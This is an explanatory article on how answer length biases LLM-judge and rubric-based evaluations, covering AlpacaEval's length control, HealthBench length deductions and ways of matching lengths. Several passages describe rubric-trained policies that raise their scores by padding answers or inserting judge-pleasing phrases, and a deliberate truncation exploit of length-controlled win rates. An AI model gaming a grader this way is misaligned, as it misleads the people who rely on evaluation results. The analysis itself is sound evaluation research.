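$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\left(q+c\,\tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)+d\,g\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term, $q$, measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall. In the last term, $g$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $d$ lets the effect of that difficulty be larger or smaller for the evaluated model than for the baseline.

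The middle term represents length. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across all instructions, and $c$ is the strength of the length effect, which the regression estimates separately for each model. The tanh function rises steeply at first and levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less.

Suppose the first and last terms are zero and $c$ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 65% chance of winning, and an answer two standard deviations longer has a 68% chance. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions. In this example, both chances return to 50%.

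The table shows how far the win rates of four models moved when the prompt asked for verbose answers instead of concise ones.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose (difference) | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 (41.4) | 41.9 to 51.6 (9.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 (10.9) | 23.0 to 23.2 (0.2) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 (13.8) | 21.6 to 33.8 (12.2) |
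| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 (15.2) | 18.2 to 30.3 (12.1) |

The adjustment worked well for the first two models. For the other two, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrank only from about 14 or 15 points to 12. Dubois and colleagues report that variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to the size of the scores, and the adjustment also raised most scores. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

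Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The website's users may favor long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the adjustment removed the whole effect of length.

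The same regression can adjust for other features of an answer, such as lists, if researchers add a term for each. Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment, called "style control," in 2024. It added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression that ranks models from users' votes. The site made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

Developers can still influence a length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to obey length limits. Changing only the requested length moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many instructions don't have a well-defined correct length, and that evaluators should state a length in the prompt.

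### A fixed deduction for rubric scores

A rubric score comes from grading one answer at a time, so there is no second answer whose length could serve as the reference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety and performance report published with that model, uses a fixed reference of 2,000 characters:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-b\times\frac{\text{average length}-2{,}000}{500}$$

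The slope, $b$, is the number of points that 500 extra characters typically add on a 100-point scale. OpenAI estimated it by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. This is more informative than comparing the scores of wordy and terse models, because a verbosity setting changes how much a model writes without changing its knowledge.

The slope is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

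GPT-5.1 had a raw HealthBench score of 64.2, and its answers averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the reference length. At 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, the deduction is 4.44 × 2.99 = 13.3 points, so the adjusted score is 50.9. GPT-5 scored 63.1 with an average of 2,904 characters. Its deduction is 1.81 × 2.99 = 5.4 points, so its adjusted score is 57.7.

| Model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score | Rank before and after |
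|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 2nd → 1st |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 1st → 5th |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 3rd → 2nd |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 5th → 4th |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 4th → 3rd |

GPT-5.1's loss of first place is fairly secure, but its fall to last place depends more on the exact slope. Its raw lead over GPT-5 was only 1.1 points, and its answers were 1,318 characters longer, so any slope above 0.42 puts GPT-5 ahead. It falls below GPT-5.4 into last place only if the slope is above 2.18, which is 27% below OpenAI's estimate. The choice of 2,000 characters as the reference doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it would shift every model's score by the same amount.

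OpenAI kept the same four slopes in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic applied OpenAI's method to its own models in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The adjustment lowered Opus 5's score from 67.1 to 57.8 on HealthBench and from 73.4 to 59.8 on HealthBench Professional. At OpenAI's slopes, those deductions imply answers averaging about 3,600 and 6,600 characters, respectively.

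### Rescoring a rubric-trained policy

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with a strong judge. Its HealthBench results include average lengths, so they can be used to illustrate OpenAI's formula.

| Checkpoint | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.2 | 2,067 | 20.8 |
| Step 125 | 27.5 | 2,859 | 22.4 |
| Step 225 | 29.3 | 3,126 | 22.6 |
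| Step 375 | 31.4 | 3,400 | 23.0 |
| Final | 30.8 | 3,444 | 22.2 |

The raw score rises by 9.6 points between the base model and the final policy, but the adjusted score rises by only about 1.4. Most of the adjusted gain comes before step 125. After that, the policy's answers get nearly 600 characters longer without a lasting improvement.

If the slope is right for this policy, hundreds of steps of training raised its score only slightly more than a higher verbosity setting would have raised the scores of OpenAI's models. The answers may still have improved, because the extra text could have included facts that users needed.

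The result also depends heavily on the slope. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the rate for HealthBench Professional, the adjusted gain would be 5.6 points. At 3.92, the rate for HealthBench Hard, the gain would become a loss of 1.2 points. Those slopes are for other sets of questions, but the gain would disappear if the true slope for HealthBench were 3.49, which is 17% above the one OpenAI uses.

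### Why another model may need a different slope

OpenAI's models scored between 55.7 and 64.2 on HealthBench, while Mahmoud and colleagues' base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 21.2. If prompted to write more, this small model might add fewer useful facts than OpenAI's models do, because it has less medical knowledge. A slope of 2.99 would then be too steep, and the adjustment would hide part of the real gain from training. But Qwen2.5-7B also has many more unmet criteria, so each extra paragraph is more likely to meet one, which would make the slope too shallow. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without running Qwen2.5-7B at several verbosity settings.

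The slope for HealthBench Consensus illustrates the second effect. It may be low partly because these criteria reward length less, but the five models also scored between 94.4 and 96.3, which left them almost no room to improve. A slope of 0.20 could be badly wrong for a model with much more room, such as the small one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which scored about 54 on similar criteria before training.

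The slope also depends on the judge. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved a policy's token limit, two judges measured very different losses of coverage, so they would have produced different slopes from the same answers. Anthropic notes in its Claude Fable 5.1 system card that changing the judge on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Such a shift would leave the slope unchanged only if it were the same for short and long answers.

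This is a concern for the Claude Opus 5 scores because Anthropic graded the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 but used a deduction based on OpenAI's models. The deduction is too small if Claude Opus 4.8 gives more credit for added detail than OpenAI's judge does, and too large if it gives less.

There is some evidence that the HealthBench slope is at least roughly right elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with concise and detailed answers, described earlier, gave a slope of 2.9 points per 500 characters on a different medical benchmark. The close match may be partly luck, since OpenAI's slopes range from 0.20 to 3.92 across versions of HealthBench.

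### Does every extra paragraph earn the same?

OpenAI's formula is linear, so it deducts as much for the fifth extra paragraph as for the first. But later paragraphs usually add fewer points, because fewer unmet criteria remain.

Suppose the first 1,000 characters beyond a reference length of 2,000 add 6 points to a score and the next 1,000 add only 1. A line fitted to the first stretch has a slope of 6 points per 1,000 characters, so it deducts 12 points from a 4,000-character answer, although length contributed only 7. A line drawn between the endpoints of the full 2,000-character range correctly deducts 7 points from that answer, but it deducts only 3.5 from a 3,000-character answer, to which length contributed 6. A linear adjustment can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, depending on which lengths researchers used to estimate it.

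The problem is most serious for very long answers. One of NAVER's two medical policies scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard with answers of roughly 8,700 characters. The formula deducts about 52 points at that length, leaving a score of about 4. An empty answer would have a raw score of about zero, and the formula would add 15.7 points because it is 2,000 characters under the reference. Taken literally, the adjusted scores would rank an empty answer above that policy.

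NAVER's choice of the other policy doesn't depend on such an extreme deduction. That policy scored 50.5 with answers of about 4,400 characters, and any slope above roughly 0.7 would put it ahead. But its adjusted lead of about 28 points is probably far too large.

Dubois and colleagues avoid this problem with the tanh function, which caps how much length can contribute. OpenAI could do something similar by fitting a curve or by restricting the adjustment to the range of lengths it tested.

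### One slope for every question

A single slope also treats all the questions in a benchmark alike. Suppose half the questions have short rubrics on which extra text earns no points, and the other half have long rubrics on which 500 extra characters earn 6 points. The average slope is then 3 points per 500 characters.

One model adds 1,000 characters to every answer in the first half and none in the second. Its average length rises by 500 characters, its raw score stays the same, and its adjusted score falls by 3 points. Another model adds the same amount of text only where the rubrics are long. Its raw score rises by 6 points, of which the adjustment removes 3.

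That outcome is fair if the long rubrics belong to complex questions whose readers need more detail, but it would be the same if the rubrics simply listed many trivial items. Rubric training rewards a policy for finding where extra text raises the score, so a trained policy might pad its answers mainly on questions with long rubrics. Subtracting the average effect of length would then leave part of the gain from padding in the adjusted score.

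Researchers could estimate separate slopes for different kinds of questions, but each would rest on fewer answers and be less precise. The regression for AlpacaEval allows for differences in difficulty between instructions, but it also assumes that each model's length effect is equally strong on all of them.

### Credit for text that nobody wrote

Both adjustments give short answers extra credit. In OpenAI's August update, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw HealthBench score of 52.1 with answers averaging 1,514 characters, and the formula raised its score to 55.0. OpenAI reports that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant on every evaluation, but on HealthBench it did so only after adjustment.

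| Model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 |

The credit is an estimate of what Luna would have scored if it had written 2,000 characters. It assumes Luna could have added text as valuable as what OpenAI's other models add at higher verbosity settings. If Luna's answers are short because it had nothing more to contribute, the credit is unwarranted. A developer might reasonably reward brevity, since many users would prefer the shorter of two equally informative answers. But that reward would reflect a judgment about what readers want, while the slope measures how much the rubric score rises with length.

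Dubois and colleagues tested how far a developer could exploit this kind of credit. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Short answers nearly always lost and full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if all its answers were full length.

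A penalty for large values of $c$ makes the regression attribute poor results to model quality first and to length only afterward. Adding it lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on models whose outputs weren't manipulated to exploit the adjustment.

### Deducting useful text

A length adjustment deducts the same amount for a useful sentence as for an equally long useless one. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they contain valuable information.

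OpenAI's method of estimating the slope probably over-corrects somewhat. When a model writes more at a higher verbosity setting, some of the added text is probably useful and some is padding. Both earn points and raise the slope, so subtracting the full effect of length also removes points that the useful text earned.

Writing more can still raise a model's adjusted score if the extra text adds more to the raw score than the adjustment deducts. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, compared with 3,308 for GPT-5.4. Its raw score was 5.3 points higher and its adjusted score 3.7 points higher. The adjustment deducted about 1.5 points for the additional 510 characters, and would have done so even if clinicians had found every word helpful.

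A small adjusted gain is therefore weak evidence of rubric overfitting on its own, because a policy that learned to include important warnings might have the same adjusted score as one that learned to pad. The adjustment can also miss overfitting. A policy that learns to insert short phrases the judge likes can gain points without adding much length, and the adjustment would leave nearly all of that gain in place.

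### When every trained answer is longer

Estimating the length effect from the base and trained models' own answers seems safer than borrowing a slope from other models, but a regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of training only if the two don't always change together. If the trained model's answer is much longer on every question, the data contain no trained answers of ordinary length and no long base answers.

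Suppose, in AlpacaEval's formula, that the trained model's answers are 2,500 to 5,000 characters longer than the base model's, and that the standard deviation of the difference, $s$, is 1,000. The tanh function then ranges only from 0.99 to almost 1, so the length term is nearly the same for every question. The regression can estimate only the sum of $q$ and $c$, and many combinations fit the judge's choices equally well. Here are three that fit a judge who picks the trained model 21% of the time, with the instruction term left at zero.

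| Model term, $q$ | Length effect, $c$ | Predicted raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 0 | −1.3 | 21% | 50% |
| +0.5 | −1.8 | 21% | 62% |

In the first row, the trained model is worse and length does not affect the judge's score. In the second, the models are equally good and the judge penalizes long answers. In the third, the trained model is better, but the judge's penalty for length outweighs the improvement. Adding questions would not help to choose between these three explanations if the trained answers remained this much longer.

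The software would still print a single number. The penalty on $c$ that protects against truncated answers pushes the estimate toward the first row, so the length-controlled win rate would be close to the raw one. A researcher might then report that the base model's advantage remains after length control, even though the regression could not have detected a length effect.

The raw result in this example is close to Mahmoud and colleagues' main medical comparison, in which rubric-free judges preferred the base model on 78.4% of prompts. The models' average answer lengths differed by 3,692 characters, or 7.4 steps of 500. If a researcher used a linear adjustment instead, each error of one point per 500 characters in the slope would change the estimated difference between the models by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale.

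Adding answers from intermediate checkpoints supplies lengths between the two extremes, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the other effects of training. In the HealthBench runs, score and length rose together for most of training. A line from the base model to the final policy has a slope of 3.49, which already includes the whole gain from training. Adjusting with that slope therefore gives an adjusted gain of exactly zero, whether the original gain came from padding or from better medical content.

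Another option is to calculate separate win rates for questions where the model's answer is longer and questions where it is shorter, then average the two. Dubois and colleagues tested this method, which they call a length-balanced win rate. It becomes unstable when one group is small. Truncating GPT-4's weak answers also raised its score by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression with the penalty. If the trained model's answers are always longer, the second group is empty and the average can't be calculated.

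To estimate how length affects these two models' scores, researchers need length to vary for some reason other than training. For example, they could ask the base model for longer answers or the trained model for shorter ones.

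## What does comparing answers of equal length show?

Comparing answers of similar length can show whether a model's advantage depends on writing longer answers. In several studies, the advantage shrank once researchers matched lengths. There is less evidence on rubric-trained policies. The main test compares two trained policies under a common length limit, so it doesn't show whether either one improved on the base model.

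Researchers can equalize length in several ways, and each answers a somewhat different question.

| Method | Question it answers | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Pair answers within a tolerance | Who wins where both models happened to write about the same amount? | Discards most prompts, and the rest may be unusual |
| Compare within length bands | How good is an answer for its length? | Lengths still differ within a band |
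| Set a common generation limit | Who wins when neither model can exceed a maximum? | Lengths can still differ, and some answers stop midway |
| Ask for a target length | How well does each model write to order? | The request changes the content |
| Cut answers off | Whose opening is better? | Removes conclusions and late warnings |
| Rewrite with the content held fixed | Does the judge respond to length itself? | The rewriter may change the quality |

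### Pairing answers within a tolerance

Pairing uses answers the models have already written. A researcher keeps only the prompts where the two answers are close in length, then recounts the wins. In this invented example, the lengths can differ by up to 10% of the longer answer.

| Prompt | Base model (characters) | Trained model (characters) | Difference | Judge prefers | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
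| Baby with a fever | 1,900 | 5,900 | 68% | Base | No |
| Neck pain after a crash | 2,200 | 6,400 | 66% | Base | No |
| Drug safety in pregnancy | 1,700 | 4,800 | 65% | Base | No |
| Chest tightness | 2,100 | 6,000 | 65% | Base | No |
| Child's rash | 1,800 | 5,100 | 65% | Base | No |
| Blood test result | 2,000 | 5,200 | 62% | Base | No |
| Knee pain when running | 2,300 | 5,600 | 59% | Base | No |
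| Seven-day meal plan | 5,200 | 5,600 | 7% | Trained | Yes |
| Comparison of six drugs | 5,000 | 5,400 | 7% | Trained | Yes |
| Note of under 100 words | 600 | 640 | 6% | Trained | Yes |

Three of the ten pairs remain after matching for length. The base model wins 7 to 3 on all the prompts, but the trained model wins 3 to 0 on the matched ones. The judge may have been penalizing long answers, and the trained model may be better without that penalty. But the matched prompts are also unusual, since two call for a long document and one sets a word limit. Matching removed all the ordinary health questions, so the matched result would be the same if training had damaged only the answers to those questions.

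Pairs remain after length matching because training barely changed the length of those answers. If the habits that lengthen answers also make them worse, matching removes the prompts where quality fell most. Loosening the tolerance wouldn't help much here, because a fourth pair qualifies only when the tolerance reaches 59%.

Sampling many answers to each prompt could produce more pairs, but only if the two models' ranges of length overlap. Suppose the base model's answers about the feverish baby run from 1,200 to 2,800 characters and the trained model's from 4,500 to 7,000. No number of samples would produce a match. If the ranges overlapped slightly, the pairs would combine the base model's longest answers with the trained model's shortest, which are not typical of either model.

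A shortage of answers of equal length could be a serious problem for Mahmoud and colleagues' main medical comparison, where the average answer nearly tripled in length. Their HealthBench answers grew less, so more of those would probably match. When lengths don't overlap, pairing makes the problem obvious because there are no pairs to compare, whereas a regression adjustment still produces a number.

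Matching answers by length can leave an unrepresentative set of prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared adding material at the end of an answer with working it into the text, keeping only cases where the two edited versions were within 25% of each other in length. This left 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the field. The original answers to these prompts were unusually short in medicine and unusually long in the other three fields.

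Some difference in length also remained after matching. In writing and dialogue, the versions with the material worked in earned 4 to 12 points more but were about 14% to 17% longer. The researchers therefore didn't attribute the extra points to the placement of the material.

Pairing works better when the same model writes both answers. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chacón Sartori and García, 2026) compared two methods of selecting passages from research papers for a model to use in its answers. The model could write at most 300 tokens with either method. A judge compared its answers to 200 questions in each of two fields. The table shows how often the newer selection method won.

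| Maximum difference in length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| None set | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |

The researchers chose the 200-character tolerance before judging began. At that tolerance, the newer method's advantage disappeared in computer science but mostly remained in materials science. Only about half of the questions were left, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for computer science runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, which includes both an even split and the original 57.4%. The interval for materials science also includes an even split. Length may explain the advantage in computer science, but the sample is too small to establish that.

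### Comparing within length bands

A researcher can keep more of the data by grouping answers into length bands. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted AlpacaEval this way in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They replaced the benchmark's single reference answer to each question with five written by GPT-4, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each model's answer with the reference in the same band.

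They used these references to test the open TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the average answer about 40% longer.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain in win rate with the usual reference | Gain with references matched by length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
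| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remained, so DPO probably did more than lengthen the answers. But the matched references also differ in quality. The judge preferred GPT-4's references of 600 to 800 words to the usual reference 71.2% of the time, but preferred those under 200 words only 20.7% of the time. A model whose answers grow from 190 to 210 words is therefore compared with much stronger references, and its win rate could fall even if its answers improve.

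Matched references could still be useful for rubric-trained policies. Each model needs only a reference of about its own length, so the base and trained models' lengths don't have to overlap. But the difference between their win rates would then depend partly on how much better GPT-4's longer references are than its shorter ones.

Lengths can also differ a lot within a band. References in the 200-to-400-word band averaged 355 words, so a 210-word answer would typically be compared with one 69% longer. This may help explain why 25 human evaluators preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the matched references only 29.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the usual references. The same model wrote both answers, so one might expect a result closer to 50%. The concise answers may have been well below the average length for their band, or they may have left out something useful.

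Hu and colleagues argue that their method is better than the length-controlled win rate because its results are closer to human verdicts. For GPT-4's answers, the judge's matched win rates were within about 1 point of the human ones, while length-controlled win rates were off by 7 to 24 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to length control, because the human verdicts included people's response to length, which length control is meant to remove.

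Fixed bands can end up empty, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted its cases by length and divided them into four equal groups. Cases with two answers were sorted by the average length, so a pair with 1,000 and 9,000 tokens would be in the same group as a pair with 5,000 each. These groups show whether judges become less reliable on long texts, but not which answer wins at equal length. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. Judges may therefore be less reliable when comparing two 8,000-character answers than when comparing two 2,000-character answers.

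### Setting a common limit

In an equal-budget test, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two policies trained on the same prompts. One learned from the ordinary weighted-sum reward and the other from ProRubric, the study's alternative reward based on groups of criteria. Both policies wrote new answers of at most 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared the answers without seeing a rubric. The ProRubric policy won 83% of the decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science.

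The ProRubric policy therefore doesn't need very long answers to beat the ordinary one. But a shared limit caps answer lengths without making them equal. Under the usual limit of 8,192 tokens, medical answers averaged 9,800 characters from the ProRubric policy and 11,700 from the ordinary policy. Both averages exceed the tighter limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, so that limit probably cut off many answers from each policy. The ordinary policy would usually have lost more text, which might account for some of ProRubric's wins. The share of answers cut off would help show how much this mattered.

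Both policies were trained on rubrics, so the 83% and 79% can't show whether ProRubric's answers were better than the base model's. The study's two judges disagreed on this at the usual limit. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model over the ProRubric policy in 1.6% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the base model in 59.7%. They also disagreed in medicine, as described earlier.

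The 2,048-token limit would do little to equalize answer lengths in a medical comparison with the base model, whose answers averaged only 3,000 characters. Shortening the trained policy's answers to that length would require a limit of around 750 tokens, which would cut off most of its usual answer.

### Asking for a target length

A model given the desired length in advance can plan a complete answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *JudgmentBench* to test how lawyers respond to length. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision and judgment. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs, so the lawyers' choices couldn't show whether they were responding to quality or length.

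The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They kept the better document in each pair and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the better document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000, which is 1,000 words longer than the better document. The model had to try again if it missed the target by more than 5%.

Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They had preferred the better document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but preferred it only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter. To separate the two influences, Yang, Chen and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

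$$\text{before}=50+Q+L \qquad \text{after}=50+Q-L$$

where $L$ is the number of percentage points associated with length and $Q$ is the number associated with everything else. The results give $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$, so the better document would win about 57% of the time if length favored neither side. Length accounts for about two-thirds of its original 20-point advantage. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 57% for the share that remains after removing length.

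This is some of the most direct evidence that length can sway expert readers, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers liked length for its own sake. The longer version of the weaker document may have contained more useful analysis, in which case $L$ includes a real improvement in quality.

Which document was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original pairs, the lawyers preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the documents differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than 961. If readers respond mainly to which document is longer, matching lengths only approximately may not remove much of the effect. However, the documents in these pairs also differed in quality, so the comparison can't establish whether readers respond this way.

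Reversing the lengths would be difficult with a rubric-trained policy. At Mahmoud and colleagues' average lengths, the base model would have to write about 9,500 characters, 4.5 times its usual length. A small model would probably have to pad heavily to get there. Asking it to match the trained model's 5,778 characters is more realistic, but would still test how well it can expand an answer rather than how well it normally answers.

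Asking the trained model for shorter answers has a similar problem, because the request may change what it includes. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system of several cooperating models, whose developers told it to "cut verbosity, never content." The instructions listed what to keep, such as drug doses and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. A good result could come from the instructions about what to keep as well as from the shorter length.

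The same developers' scores by length band show why a length target shouldn't be too short. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The developers attribute the low scores to missing content. But the bands contain answers to different questions, so they don't show how much a given answer's score would fall if the system shortened it.

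### Cutting answers off

Cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one makes their lengths exactly equal, but it may remove the most important part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces an answer to an emergency in which the ordinary rubric-trained policy writes 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. Cutting the answer at 2,000 characters would remove that instruction, while cutting it at 3,000 would keep it, so a small change in the cutoff could change the verdict.

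Soumik made his incomplete answers by cutting complete ones to roughly 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence. As described earlier, judges nearly always preferred the complete versions. A cut answer can still show what a reader would learn before giving up partway through. That is a reasonable way to test an answer about an emergency, but it is unfair to a research plan that leaves its limitations until the end.

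However, judges don't always give cut answers lower scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared 35 cut-off answers from a dental-hygiene assistant with 365 complete ones. For relevance, Qwen3.8-27B gave the cut-off answers an average of 0.607 and the complete ones 0.990, while Granite-4.2-30B gave them nearly identical averages of 0.979 and 0.992. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off answers slightly more complete, at 0.807 compared with 0.781. All the cut-off answers came from one small model, so they may have differed from the others in more than their endings. Still, the result of comparing cut answers may depend heavily on which judge scores them.

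### Rewriting with the content held fixed

A rewriter can shorten or lengthen an answer while trying to keep its meaning. If a judge then scores the two versions differently, length might be the reason, but the rewriter may also have fixed mistakes, changed the tone or dropped facts.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this problem by rewriting twice. They shorten a long answer, then lengthen the shortened version, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original:

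$$\text{length effect}=\text{score of re-lengthened version}-\text{score of shortened version}$$

Suppose a long answer scores 60, its shortened version scores 50 because it lost two useful facts, and the re-lengthened version scores 53. Comparing the original with the shortened version attributes 10 points to length. Comparing the two rewrites attributes only 3, because both lack those facts. For answers that start out short, the researchers lengthen first and then shorten.

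They tested the correction on movie reviews, adding misspellings only to reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then changed whether a review began with a vowel. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, gave one misspelled review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Changing the opening back left it at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the first letter appear to be worth 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

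Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller estimated effect of length than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Much of the apparent preference for length came from other differences between those answers.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is plausible for fixing spelling but less so for changing length. A rewriter may add new facts when lengthening a short answer, then remove them when shortening it again. The comparison would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

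Later studies use related designs. *CoLD* (2025) tested models that grade individual steps in mathematical solutions. It lengthened the steps by duplicating text or rewriting it more wordily. Repetition is itself a fault, so a lower score for duplicated text wouldn't necessarily mean that the grader penalizes length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compared a lengthened rewrite with a shortened rewrite of the same answer. Reward models trained with its method to resist length bias showed almost no preference between the two.

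These studies test the grader, not whether a policy has improved. To test the policy, a researcher could have a rewriter shorten the trained model's answers to the length of the base model's, then have a judge without the rubric compare the two sets. But the rewriter might repair faults that the test is meant to detect, for example by moving a buried instruction to call 911 to the top of an answer. Rewriting the base model's answers too would offset any general improvement in the prose, but not a repair that only the trained model's answers needed.

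## Is length the cause of the damage or a by-product?

Rubric training changes length and content together, so comparing finished answers can't fully separate them. Researchers can instead change the training, by limiting how much the policy writes or changing what they reward. In the main experiment, shortening answers by 42% restored almost none of the lost quality, while changing how the reward combines criteria restored about a third of it. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, and policies that stayed closer to the base model's length did much better. The first few thousand extra characters may therefore do a lot of harm, even if later ones do little.

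### How ProRubric groups criteria

The main experiment comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whose alternative reward, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{W_1G_1+W_2G_2+\cdots+W_KG_K}{W_1+W_2+\cdots+W_K}$$

Here $W_1$ is the combined weight of the criteria in the first group, and $G_1$ is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault holds when the answer avoids the fault.

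ProRubric divides the 233-point car-accident rubric discussed earlier into four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). Suppose an answer misses only the 10-point criterion on urgent warning signs, and that this criterion belongs to the emergency group. The ordinary reward is 223/233, or 0.96. With grouping, the answer loses all 59 of the emergency points and scores 174/233, or 0.75.

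Grouping also lowers the value of improving on isolated easy items and raises the value of completing a nearly finished group. If four equally weighted criteria together carry 40% of a rubric's weight, then in the ordinary sum, raising the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points always adds 1 point to the expected reward on a 100-point scale. If the four form a group and the chances are independent, the same improvement adds only 0.5 points when the policy meets each of the other three half the time, but 2.9 points when it meets each of them 90% of the time.

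Grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, such as burying the main advice. ProRubric therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, which states when the group earns no credit regardless of what else the answer contains. In the accident example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge reads the paragraph and gives one verdict for the whole group.

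Points still add up across groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by completing another, but ProRubric cuts the number of items that can offset each other from around 30 to at most five.

### Shorter answers did not score better

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts three times with each of several versions of the reward. Because ProRubric changes both the wording and the grouping of the criteria, they also tested two versions that kept every criterion word for word. One grouped the criteria, and the other had the judge give a single grade for the whole checklist. The table shows the average scores that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave.

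| Training reward | Held-out physician criteria | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
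| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Halving the response limit raised the physician score by only 1.1 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. If the damage were proportional to the added length, each thousand of the ordinary policy's 8,700 extra characters would have lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing 4,900 of them should have raised it by about 16.

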